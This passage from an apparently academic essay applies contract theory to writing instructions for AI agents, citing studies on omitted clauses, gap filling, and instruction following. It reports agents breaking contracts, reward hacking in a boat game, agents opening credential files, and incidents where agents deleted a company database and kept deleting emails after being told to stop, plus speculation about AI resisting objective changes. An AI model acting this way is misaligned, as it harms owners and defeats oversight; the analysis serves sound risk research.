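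Sawyer's account is a practitioner's impression of how lawyers work. Language models may speed up the process she describes, but they can't have caused the growth that Coates measured before 2014. Even if drafting takes less work, the other side's lawyers still have to read the extra pages.

A page count therefore can't show whether someone chose a clause or it came with the document. Comparing which terms appear in which deals helps. *Managing Disputes through Contract* (Coates, 2012) examined the dispute provisions in 120 randomly chosen merger contracts from 2007 and 2008. These provisions varied with the company's ownership, industry and state of incorporation, as we would expect if lawyers fit them to the deal. But they also varied with the law firms' experience.

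### A cheap clause that most contracts lack

Julian Nyarko used the choice-of-forum clause to test whether parties deliberately decide what to leave out of their contracts. This clause sets where the parties will settle a dispute, either in the courts of a named place or before an arbitrator. It takes a sentence or two to write, and American law students learn about it in their first year.

A dispute at the telecommunications company Sprint shows what can happen when a contract doesn't say where the parties can sue. Sprint had promised its regional partners that it would not compete with them in their areas. When it announced a merger with Nextel in 2004, the partners wanted to stop it. Their contracts said which law applied but not which court would hear such a suit, so they sued in both Delaware and Illinois. The proceedings became so costly that Sprint eventually bought eight of its ten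 partners, one of them for $4.3 billion.

Suppose adding a forum clause costs $250 of a lawyer's time, and a fight over where to hold a lawsuit costs $200,000. The clause is worth adding if the chance of such a fight is greater than one in 800. If the lawyer puts the clause in a template used for 100 contracts, the chance in each contract only has to be greater than one in 80,000. The cost theory therefore predicts that nearly every commercial contract will have a forum clause.

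Nyarko (2021), in *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, found that many contracts do not name a forum for disputes. According to a 2019 draft, he used a computer program to search 507,852 contracts that companies filed with the American securities regulator between 2000 and 2016. Only 44 percent named a forum, although 75 percent named the law that applied. Most companies included a forum clause in some contracts and left it out of others.

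To find out why, Nyarko compared pairs of similar contracts between the same companies. A change of law firm roughly doubled the chance that only one of the two had the clause. The companies' own chief lawyers had little or no effect.

Nyarko tested whether companies choose a law firm because they like its forms. He looked at clients who had to find a new firm after theirs collapsed. If they cared about the clause, they should have moved to a firm that drafted it similarly, but their contracts changed. He also followed 49 lawyers who had to leave collapsed firms. Clients were about as likely to stay with a lawyer who changed the wording as with one who kept it.

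He then looked at contracts that two law firms had worked on. By comparing the opening text with each firm's earlier contracts, he could usually tell which firm had supplied the first draft. The final contract had a forum clause 87 percent of the time when that firm's template included one, and 15 percent of the time when it didn't. The other firm's habits made almost no difference, so lawyers who normally used the clause apparently didn't ask for it when the other side's draft lacked one.

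The lawyers also had good reasons to change their templates, because two changes in the law had made forum clauses more useful. In 2011 the US Supreme Court began to limit where a plaintiff can sue a company that has not agreed to a forum, and in 2013 it told federal courts to enforce forum clauses in all but exceptional cases. Nyarko found no sign that lawyers used the clauses more as a result, even in contracts that chose a court outside the parties' home states, where the changes should have mattered most.

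### How much copying explains

These results are a serious problem for the claim that parties choose what to omit. If the same two companies make the same kind of deal twice, a forum clause should be worth about the same to them both times, even if they change law firms. Unless the clause is worth almost exactly what it costs, they made a mistake either by including it in one deal or by leaving it out of the other.

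The other two explanations for missing clauses don't explain why forum clauses appear or not depending on whose lawyer wrote the first draft. One is that proposing a forum clause might make a party seem to expect a lawsuit. The other is that a clause might conceivably cause arguments about something else.

A defender of rational omission could reply that lawyers choose what to leave out. Revising a template takes their time, while the client bears most of the loss if a clause is missing. Eggleston and colleagues worried that lawyers include too much because they earn more from complicated contracts. Nyarko's evidence suggests that the same lawyers may also leave out clauses that nobody asks about. In both cases, the contract may suit the lawyer better than the parties who sign it.

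The omission may also usually do little harm. Most contracts never lead to a lawsuit, and a court will often be available even without the clause. Sprint's experience was unusual, so it doesn't show how large the average loss is. If that loss is small, busy lawyers may be right to ignore the matter, although they could settle it permanently by adding one sentence to a template.

Copying doesn't fully explain forum clauses either. More than half of loan, merger, sales and licensing agreements contain one, while employee pension and stock plans rarely do. Nyarko cites an earlier study in which only 13.5 percent of merger agreements named no forum. Of the contracts in which Nyarko could identify a law firm, 74 percent have the clause. These differences fit the prediction that people take more care when more is at stake. Templates mainly help explain why some contracts for similar deals have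 the clause and others don't.

Nyarko warns against extending his results to every kind of term. His study is not an experiment, and a forum clause is less important than the price. Lawyers he interviewed said they would not reopen the price to get a different forum. Parties negotiate some other terms closely. An American Bar Association study that he cites compared takeover contracts by the buyer's size relative to the price it paid. About half the contracts protected the seller from claims for certain indirect losses when the buyer was worth less than ten times the price, compared with only a fifth when it was worth more than 200 times the price.

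Close attention from lawyers doesn't guarantee that a clause matters. Lawyers bargain hard over "material adverse change" clauses, but according to Nyarko, no Delaware court let a buyer withdraw from a deal under one until October 2018. He acknowledges that the clause may still have affected how people renegotiated before then. But lawyers may pay more attention to it than to a forum clause because other lawyers do, not because it is worth more to their clients.

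The evidence therefore supports different theories for different terms. The Air Force's price terms changed with the engine and the supplier, and new legal risks led to new clauses in merger agreements. Copying would be a poor explanation for either change, but it is a much better one for standard clauses that the business people never discuss.

If parties leave a template's gaps unfilled, default rules matter more. Shavell argues for filling gaps with the term most parties want, on the assumption that parties who want a different term will write it when enough is at stake. Many companies in Nyarko's sample had a great deal at stake and still did not write their own term. A bad default may therefore affect many contracts for years, even when parties could easily write a different term.

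Copying also weakens Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's evidence about pandemics and financial crises. A bank may leave crises out of its loan contracts only because its old form did not mention them, so copying could explain the missing clauses as well as a fear of arguments does.

Contracts from before and after 2020 could help to separate these theories. Almost everyone learned at the same time that a pandemic was a real risk, and neither side of a typical contract had private information about the next one. If parties weigh the cost of a clause against its benefit, pandemic clauses should have appeared quickly wherever a closure would be expensive. If parties mostly copy earlier contracts, the clauses should have spread one template at a time, and two similar deals by the same company should differ when different law firms drafted them. If parties fear arguments about fairness, they should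 have avoided the clause even when they rewrote the rest of the form. The spread of "fraud" definitions after a single article shows that lawyers can change their templates quickly once they focus on a subject, so habit alone would not explain a lasting absence of pandemic clauses.

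## How the costs change when the instructions go to an AI agent

Suppose a flooring company uses an AI agent to order the oak for each customer's floor. The agent's instructions, like the kitchen owner's contract, don't mention shortages. In a shortage, the builder might have asked for another $500 to switch to maple. The agent won't ask for money, but it may order the maple within seconds, and the customer may not find out until the boards arrive.

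### A stated objective as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that people who set an objective for an AI system face the same problem as people who write contracts. The argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to score highly on a reward function, a formula that gives a value to each action in each situation. No designer can choose the right value for everything that might happen. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

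AI designers leave things out of objectives for many of the same reasons that drafters leave them out of contracts. They don't think of every situation, or they decide that more engineering isn't worth the cost. Sometimes nobody knows how to make a system learn what they want, much as drafters may leave out an event because a party couldn't prove it in court. Designers may also start with a rough objective and plan to revise it, as parties to a contract plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that flawed objectives are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete objective.

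They then argue that gaps do less harm in human contracts because law and custom add terms that nobody wrote. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over, because its reward function gives the vase no value. A worker whose contract pays her by the box and doesn't mention vases will walk around it. She knows her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would feel ashamed.

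A rule against breaking things would not adequately replace that term, because the boxes might contain medical supplies that patients urgently need, or the patients might consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build systems that can predict whether a community would condemn an act in a particular situation, and that count that condemnation against the act. They don't propose programming a community's values into a machine, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

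Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote this before people routinely gave AI agents instructions in ordinary language. Language models learn from human writing, so they pick up a good deal about what people expect without anyone listing it. This gives them much of the ability to predict that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted, but it doesn't ensure that an agent gives its predictions enough weight. Other researchers have worked on enforcement. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a system that blocks an agent's action unless the agent can prove that the action respects the agreed constraints. They accept that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms.

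### Wording, searching and reading

A sentence in an agent's instructions may apply to thousands of jobs. Suppose it takes $50 of an employee's time to write and check "if oak is late, ask the customer before ordering another wood". Oak is late for three percent of orders, and without the sentence the agent would order maple instead. One customer in ten would insist on oak, and giving that customer maple costs the company $4,000.

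For a single floor, the sentence prevents an average loss of $12, so it isn't worth writing. If the agent orders wood for 5,000 floors a year, the sentence prevents 15 mistakes that would cost $60,000 in total. The agent would have to ask about each of 150 shortages, but even at $20 per question, that costs only $3,000. A bank that uses the same form for thousands of loans has a similar advantage, except that any borrower may object to a new clause.

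Searching for contingencies also takes less effort. The company can have a language model list things that might go wrong, and can study the first hundred orders before letting the agent handle the rest. Someone still has to decide what the company wants in each event, as the restaurant partners did when they considered what to do if their landlord sold the building.

The buyers in Tirole's model search too much partly because they fear a hold-up. An agent working for the company gains nothing from a hold-up, and it doesn't sell the company anything at a discount. So *h* and *d* in his formula are both zero, and the company has the right incentive to search. But *a*, the cost of fixing a problem later, now includes the cost of every order the agent gets wrong before somebody notices.

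Reading costs change in a similar way. In Rasmusen's model, a party reads a proposed clause carefully because the other side may have written it to mislead her. An agent usually has no such reason to distrust its owner's instructions, though an email from a stranger may contain text meant to redirect it. An agent also rereads its instructions for each job. Each reading costs very little, but if an instruction were so long that the agent overlooked part of it, the mistake could recur in thousands of jobs. An employee also has to check that a new sentence doesn't contradict an old one.

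### When the agent interprets the instruction

In Shavell's model of interpretation, a court fills the gaps in a contract, but in practice few gaps reach a court. An AI agent has to deal immediately with every gap it meets, often without anyone seeing. A short instruction can therefore work well only if the agent is good at guessing what its owner would have written.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested how well people and language models can work out a missing term from the rest of a contract. They took three real contracts, hid a clause in each, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers chose among four possible outcomes. In one dispute, a musician cancels a concert after an injury, and the reader has to decide whether the agency that arranged the concert still gets its commission. The hidden clause grants the commission unless the agency was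 grossly negligent.

Members of the public chose correctly 55 percent of the time, and lawyers and judges 59 percent. Six language models averaged 88 percent, ranging from 70 to 100 percent. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. Arbel and Hoffman also tested the models on 119 recent commercial contracts, with one clause hidden in each, and the models were right 87 percent of the time.

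| What the models had to predict | What they could read | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses from the three contracts | The rest of the contract | 88% |
| Clauses from the three contracts | Only the contract's title | 68% |
| Clauses among the 119 that followed the usual legal or market rule | The rest of the contract | 94% |
| Clauses among the 119 that reversed the usual rule | The rest of the contract | 60% |

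The last two figures are less certain, because another language model decided which clauses were usual.

The models relied heavily on what such contracts normally contain. They predicted the hidden clause in a law firm's fee agreement just as well without seeing the agreement, but for the concert contract, their accuracy fell almost to chance when they couldn't see it. All six models missed the same five of the 119 clauses, each of which reversed a usual rule. One let a company with a licence transfer its rights to anyone without asking permission.

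A model can also get the main point right but the details wrong. In a dispute over unwanted bottles, the models correctly answered in 84 runs that the buyer had to pay for them. But in all 84, they were wrong about the price the manufacturer could charge, usually because they chose one from elsewhere in the contract.

These results probably overstate how well an agent would fill gaps in an instruction. The parties had written the missing clauses, so the rest of the contract could contain clues about what they said. The concert contract, for example, stated elsewhere that a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission. Most instructions are also much shorter than a contract, so an agent has less context and must rely more on what people usually want. But an instruction often has only one author, so the agent doesn't have to guess what two parties with opposing interests would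 have agreed to.

The difference between usual and unusual terms matters most for someone deciding what to write. In the 119 contracts, the models got 6 percent of the usual clauses wrong and 40 percent of the unusual ones. If the same were true of instructions, writing down an unusual wish would prevent a mistake about six times as often as writing down a usual one.

Repeated use makes consistent mistakes more harmful. Katz observed that a large trader can tolerate judges' random errors because they average out over many contracts. But an agent may misunderstand an instruction the same way every time. Having a second model check the first may not help much, because both may make the same mistake. On two of the five clauses that all six models missed, they all chose the same wrong answer.

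### Asking and changing the instruction

An agent that notices a gap can ask what to do. In the flooring example, ordering maple without asking has a 10 percent chance of causing a $4,000 loss, so an answer is worth $400. If the customer is at her desk, asking her takes little time. But she may be asleep, and by morning another buyer may have taken the last of the maple. If waiting costs more than $400 on average, the agent should order without asking.

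The agent also has to recognize that it needs to ask. The instruction "order oak" is general enough to apply during the shortage, so an agent that orders oak and waits six months has followed it.

Changing an instruction is much easier than changing a contract. The company doesn't need to get or pay for the agent's consent, so there is no hold-up. Schwartz and Watson found that parties might want to make renegotiation costly to protect a seller's investment, but an agent has no investment to protect. The company can correct the instruction today and have the agent follow it on the next order.

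That freedom doesn't extend to what the agent has already done. If it has bought maple from a timber merchant, the company may need the merchant's consent to cancel. The company then faces the usual costs of renegotiation, because the merchant has its own interests.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider powerful AI systems that resist changes to their objectives. People might have to "buy out" such a system, much as a party may demand payment to give up a favourable contract. They call this speculative. One possible remedy is to design the system to treat its objective as an uncertain estimate, so that it has a reason to value human corrections.

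### Whether signalling and grievance still matter

Asking for a clause can weaken a party's position by revealing something the other party can use. The caterer in the festival example could charge more once it knew a sponsor might withdraw. The flooring company's agent can't raise its price when the company mentions late deliveries. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise think that explanations based on strategic behaviour apply less obviously to AI than those based on cost or limited foresight.

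They do suggest that an agent's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign that its aims are close to its owner's, because the further apart their aims are, the more the agent loses when a person overrides its decisions. But an agent could exploit this by asking only about decisions where it has little to lose.

The argument about grievance is also hard to apply to an agent. The nanny feels cheated when she compares her pay for Saturday with the rate for late evenings, but an agent receives no pay. The experiments on grievance and trust described earlier all tested people, so they don't show that an agent works less well if its instructions seem unfair or distrustful. A language model trained on human writing might imitate an offended worker, but researchers would have to test this before counting it as a drawback of writing longer instructions.

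Badly chosen incentives can cause similar trouble without any resentment. A firm that pays only for fast repairs may get careless ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same argument to a self-driving car. It is fairly easy to reward a car for arriving quickly, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. A strong reward for speed may therefore make the car less likely to make room, so the designer may do better with a weaker reward.

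### What happened when agents wrote the contracts

Signalling and distrust may matter again when an agent negotiates with someone else's agent. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied such negotiations with ContractSim, a test in which one language model acts as a caterer and another as its customer. They used three leading models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, in every combination, and the models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations.

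Each contract covered eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. In some versions, prices changed, ingredients spoiled and orders arrived short, and only the caterer knew how likely these problems were. The two sides couldn't communicate or renegotiate after signing, so they had good reason to plan for such problems. They could have let the caterer make up missing dishes in the next delivery or replace one dish with another, or let the customer deduct missing dishes from the next payment.

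None of the 159 contracts had such a clause. The models added some when the researchers told them to be wary of default and to consider contingency clauses, but this did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep.

The researchers' measure of completeness partly explains the small effect. They assumed that both sides tried to keep the contract, and calculated the average share of delivery rounds before the first breach. For example, if the caterer has a 10 percent chance of first failing in the fourth of five rounds and otherwise never fails, the contract scores 96 percent, because a failure would put the last two rounds in breach. The actual contracts averaged 93.8 percent without any contingency clauses, so there was little room to improve. The models also had to state every price, quantity and payment, which prevented the most obvious omissions.

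Sajja and colleagues calculated that the contracts could have produced higher gains, without becoming less reliable, if they had included contingency clauses. In one version with high uncertainty, only three of the nine combinations of models negotiated contracts that left both sides better off than with no deal.

The models seem to have behaved more like Nyarko's lawyers, who could have added a forum clause in a sentence but generally didn't if the first draft lacked one, than like parties protecting private information. The caterer might have avoided proposing these clauses because asking for permission to make up missing dishes later suggests that some will be missing. But the models included the clause once the researchers recommended it, even though it would have revealed just as much then.

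These results suggest that contracts won't become complete just because AI makes drafting cheap. The models could write a clause at almost no cost, but they didn't do so unless prompted, and the clauses they then added didn't help much. Even when drafting is cheap, the parties still have to work out which events matter and what to do about them. However, the results come from three models in one simulated business, and the prompt warned the customer only about default by the caterer. Models given a good checklist of likely problems might write better clauses.

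ContractSim also shows what can happen when an instruction omits something most people would take for granted. In a separate set of games, the researchers gave the models ready-made contracts and told them to maximize their own gain, but did not tell them to keep the contract. Even when the other side kept its promises, the models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate came from GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived.

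When the researchers told the models to avoid breaking the contract, or warned that a breach might lose them future business, the rates fell to between about 3 and 13 percent. The models' training presumably covered the norm that customers pay their bills, but the objective in their instructions had more influence on what they did. They may also have responded as if the exercise were a game in which breaking a contract was allowed. Someone who sends an agent to get the best deal would still be unwise to assume that it will keep their promises without being told to.

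### Fixed rules and judgement in the developers' own instructions

The companies that build language models also have to decide how much to specify, and their choices affect every task a model performs. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies mainly on the models' judgement. It absolutely prohibits a short list of actions, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. For most other matters, it describes what a model should care about and leaves the model to weigh the circumstances.

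Anthropic's reasons resemble the arguments for rules and standards in contracts. Rules make behaviour more predictable, violations easier to identify and the model harder to manipulate, but they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic therefore prefers fixed rules when mistakes would be severe or the model's judgement may not be reliable enough.

It also warns that a narrow rule could affect how the model behaves elsewhere. Suppose developers train a model to recommend professional help whenever a user mentions an emotional problem, even when this doesn't help the user. The model might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs, and do the same on other subjects. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart similarly argue that a clause covering one event can cause trouble when a different event happens, though in their theory the trouble comes from what people feel entitled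 to.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as of the end of 2025, is more like contract law in separating mandatory rules from default rules. Its highest-level rules apply whatever a user or software developer writes, and mostly forbid serious harms. Many of its other provisions are defaults that developers or users can replace. OpenAI tries to fix only the rules it considers necessary for everyone, because people use its models for so many different purposes.

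Both documents also deal with agents that work alone for long periods. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid stopping to ask unnecessary questions, since waiting can waste a lot of time, but to consider asking before it does something destructive. OpenAI wants the user and the agent to agree on which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. Such an agreement is much like Simon's employment contract, in which the museum director can choose the assistant's task each week but can't order him to clear out the attic.

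## Working out how much to write for an AI agent

To apply the rule for contract clauses to an AI agent, its owner also has to consider how many times the agent will run, how likely it is to go wrong without the clause, and how much a longer instruction adds to the cost of each run. The clause is worth writing if

*n* × *p* × *q* × *L* > *w* + *n* × *r*

Here *n* is the number of runs, *p* is the probability that the event comes up in a run, *q* is the chance that the agent's own judgement then goes wrong, and *L* is the loss if it does. The clause costs *w* to write and adds *r* to the cost of each run.

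Suppose the flooring company has an agent that updates its customer records, and expects to run it 200 times. A clause costs $5 to write and $0.02 per run, or $9 in total. These figures are invented, as are the probabilities and losses below.

In 0.5 percent of runs, deleting some data looks like a quick way to finish the job. Without an instruction against it, the agent would delete something important in 10 percent of those runs, losing the company $50,000 each time. The expected loss is $25 per run, or $5,000 over 200 runs, so the company should spend $9 on a clause that forbids deletion.

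In 5 percent of runs, the agent has to enter an address with an unusual layout. It formats 5 percent of these addresses wrongly, and each mistake costs $5 of somebody's time to fix. The expected loss over 200 runs is only $2.50, so the company should leave this clause out, even though this event is ten times as likely as the other event.

### Questions and overlooked clauses

The agent could also ask what to do. Suppose a question takes $10 of an employee's time, and the agent fails to notice 30 percent of the cases where it should ask. The company can expect one deletion case in 200 runs. In that case, the agent has a 70 percent chance of asking, which adds $7 to the expected cost, and a 30 percent chance of relying on its own judgement, which adds $1,500. The total of $1,507 is much less than $5,000 but far more than $9.

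However, the $9 figure is right only if the agent always obeys the clause. If it obeys 90 percent of the time and otherwise relies on its own judgement, the company still loses $500 on average, for a total of $509.

| | Deleting data | Formatting an address |
|---|---|---|
| No clause, and the agent never asks | $5,000 | $2.50 |
| No clause, and the agent asks if it notices | $1,507 | $70.75 |
| A clause that the agent always obeys | $9 | $9 |
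| A clause that the agent obeys 90% of the time | $509 | $9.25 |

Asking about addresses is the worst choice because each $10 question prevents an average loss of 25 cents.

The $509 estimate is also right only if the agent's judgement is as good when it overlooks the clause as at other times, and it may be worse. If the 10 percent of cases in which the agent overlooks the clause were the same 10 percent in which its judgement fails, the clause would prevent nothing, and the company would lose $5,009 on average.

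### Which figures would change the answer

The next table shows how much a single figure would have to change to reverse each decision, assuming the agent always obeys the clause and the other figures stay the same.

| | Omit the deletion clause if this is | Write the formatting clause if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a mistake | Below $90 | Above $18 |
| Chance of the event in a run | Below 1 in 111,000 | Above 18% |
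| Chance that the agent's judgement goes wrong | Below 1 in 5,600 | Above 18% |
| Cost of writing the clause | Above $4,996 | No figure is low enough |
| Added cost per run | Above about $25 | No figure is low enough |
| Number of runs | No number is low enough | No number is high enough |

Rough estimates are enough for the company to decide about deletion, because the clause would be worth writing even if they were off by a factor of 500. The formatting decision is closer. If the company wanted an unusual format and the agent got it wrong 40 percent of the time, the clause would prevent $20 of mistakes and be worth its $9 cost.

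The formatting clause isn't worth including, however many runs there are, because it adds 2 cents to the cost of each run and prevents an average loss of only 1.25 cents per run.

A deletion clause is better than relying on the agent to ask questions if the agent obeys the clause more often than it notices that it should ask. With the figures above, that means obeying it more than about 70 percent of the time.

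### How well models guess what nobody wrote

The chance that an agent's judgement goes wrong depends heavily on what the owner left out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements people might have for a model that explains code, advises travellers or describes products. They left some out of the instructions and checked whether three models met them anyway.

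In 41 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The figure was 71 percent for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 23 percent for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as a travel adviser mentioning visas if the trip is abroad. Models were therefore worst at guessing these conditional requirements, which are the closest match to the contingencies that contract drafters worry about.

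Developers were not very good at judging what a model needs to be told. The models reliably met 65 percent of the requirements in existing prompts even when those requirements were left out. Similarly, in Arbel and Hoffman's test with contracts, models rarely missed usual clauses but often missed unusual ones.

An agent that correctly guesses what its instructions leave out may stop doing so when its model is updated. When Yang and colleagues compared versions of the same models, about 6 percent of unstated requirements became at least 20 percent less reliable after an update, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to produce skimmable text when the instructions didn't ask for it. An owner who leaves something out because the agent already does it should check that it still does when the model changes.

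The three models are now old, and the strongest of them guessed best, so newer models probably need fewer reminders. But the tests covered written answers, and an agent that acts on its guesses can do more harm.

### What suffers when part of the task is missing

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Each of its 48 tasks had seven versions. One version gave the goal, the context (such as which files to use) and the limits on what the agent could do. Each of the other six left out one of these three or made it ambiguous. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and manage its working information, for a total of 20,160 runs.

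A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and kept to all the limits in the full version, including any that its own instructions omitted.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
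| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Most agents didn't finish when the instructions lacked a clear goal. Without clear limits, they finished about as often as they did with them, but they did things the owner would have forbidden. In a task that required creating a storage area on a server, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness succeeded in all three runs whether or not the instructions stated the limits. When the limits weren't stated, it also opened a file of master credentials every time.

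The zero in the last row makes the agents' judgement look worse than it is. Nobody had told the agents about these limits, and the researchers deliberately gave them tools that would break them. In ordinary work, an agent may never come across such a tool. But the result shows that an agent can't be relied on to infer from the goal alone what it may open or change.

It also shows that agents seldom ask about missing limits, where asking matters most. They asked in about a third of the runs with no goal, probably because they could hardly proceed without one, but in only 5 percent of the runs with missing limits. An agent that doesn't know about a limit has no obvious reason to stop and ask. If the records agent asked in only 5 percent of deletion cases, relying on its questions would cost the company about $4,750 instead of $1,507.

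Nobody answered the agents' questions in the test. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under complete instructions. Success with a missing goal would then rise from 12.5 to 36.6 percent, but success with missing limits would rise only to 3.2 percent. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked questions in 27 percent of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 9 to 11 percent in the other three harnesses.

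When the instructions were complete, the agents kept to the limits in 98.7 percent of runs. At that rate, the deletion clause would cut the company's expected cost from $509 to $74. If the clause left the limits ambiguous and the agent kept to them only 46.6 percent of the time, the expected cost would be about $2,680. But these runs lasted at most five minutes, and an agent may be more likely to lose track of a limit during a longer job.

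### How many instructions a model can follow

An added clause can also make the agent less likely to follow the others. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. With 500 instructions, even the best models followed only 68 percent, and models tended to favour the earlier ones.

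That limit has risen a lot since then. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the test in May 2026, in which the newer models handled 500 words easily. GPT 5.5 included 99 percent of the words in most tests with up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of the words when given 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half when given 2,000.

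A recent model can therefore probably keep track of an instruction with fifty clauses. But an instruction to include a word is easy to follow, because the model doesn't have to recognise that an event has happened or weigh one instruction against another. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, accepts that the result doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long file.

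When the requirements were more realistic, much shorter lists gave models trouble. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one, but GPT-4o met only 85 percent of its requirements when the instructions listed 19. Some of the requirements conflicted with each other, but many of the ones GPT-4o missed did not.

That is a drop of about three-quarters of a percentage point for each added requirement. In the records example, each percentage-point drop in obedience to the deletion clause costs the company $50. If the formatting clause had this effect, it would cost $38 in extra deletions, on top of the original $9, to prevent $2.50 of formatting mistakes. The drop would probably be smaller with a newer model, but even a tenth of it would cost more than the formatting clause saves.

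Some tests make long instructions look worse by counting an answer as correct only if it follows every rule. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test of five models in which almost every answer broke at least one rule once there were 80. Even a model that follows each rule 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in only about 9 percent of its answers. An owner who wants to prevent a deletion needs to know how often the agent obeys the clause forbidding it when deletion comes up.

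The rate also depends on what the clause requires. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided forbidden words 99.6 percent of the time but met a readability target only 60 percent of the time. A single figure such as 90 percent can therefore be too low for a simple prohibition and much too high for a harder instruction.

AI agents follow instructions less reliably during long jobs. Kutomanov reports on a 2026 test that used conversations of 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, models' accuracy fell by more than 11 percent when they had a single instruction to follow, and by more than 38 percent when they had several at once.

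### What a longer instruction file costs

Software developers often keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents alongside their code. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 projects, with the developers' own file, an AI-generated file, or no file. They also tested generated files on 300 tasks from better-known projects.

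The developers' files increased the share of tasks that agents completed correctly by 2.4 percent on average, which could easily be chance. The generated files raised costs by 20 to 23 percent and slightly reduced the share of tasks completed correctly, though that reduction could also be chance.

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool that installs Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise they almost never used it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But descriptions of how a project was organized, which are common in such files, didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

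The developers' files averaged 641 words in about ten sections. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2, a file added roughly 15 cents to the cost of a run. That is about 1.5 cents a section, so the invented figure of 2 cents a clause is about right for those models. With the two cheaper models in the study, a file added one or two cents.

The time and money a clause takes depend less on its length than on the work it leads to. "Run every test before you finish" is short, but it can make every run slower and more expensive. An owner who counts only the cost of reading the words will think such a clause is almost free.

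*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) similarly found no improvement in correctness from general files of this kind in three Python projects, though it could not rule out a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. Giving the agent selected parts of the file did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite.

Both studies measured whether the finished code worked. A clause that requires the company's usual tool, or forbids the agent from touching customer data, can be valuable even if it doesn't make the code more likely to pass a test. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend including only special requirements that the agent can't find in the project's existing documents.

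### Limits that agents broke

In April 2026, a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of the software company PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. Its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026).

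The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, put more of the blame on the systems around the agent. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that a single command could delete both the data and the backups without confirmation, and that the agent had access to a token with broad permissions. Some details come from the agent's own account, which may be unreliable. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* (2026) notes that the company eventually got the data back.

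Two months earlier, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, had asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's working information, and she said her instruction was lost in the process (quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). The agent began deleting emails and carried on when she told it to stop, so she had to shut it down from the computer it was running on, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

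These cases show that agents sometimes break a written limit, but not how often, because nobody reports the runs in which an agent obeys. The cases also suggest that the same agent can both disobey rules and have bad judgement, as in the version of the example where the deletion clause prevents nothing. An agent with good judgement would probably have asked before deleting a database, even without a rule.

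The company can protect its records by removing the agent's permission to delete them. Once the company has written the clause, removing the permission is worth up to $500 if the agent judges as well as usual when it overlooks the clause, and up to $5,000 if its judgement fails in exactly those cases. An employee would then have to handle the one deletion case that the company expects, which might take $10 of her time. But the restriction has to cover every way the agent could delete the records. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that its owners didn't know would allow the deletion.

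### Choosing between a clause, a question and judgement

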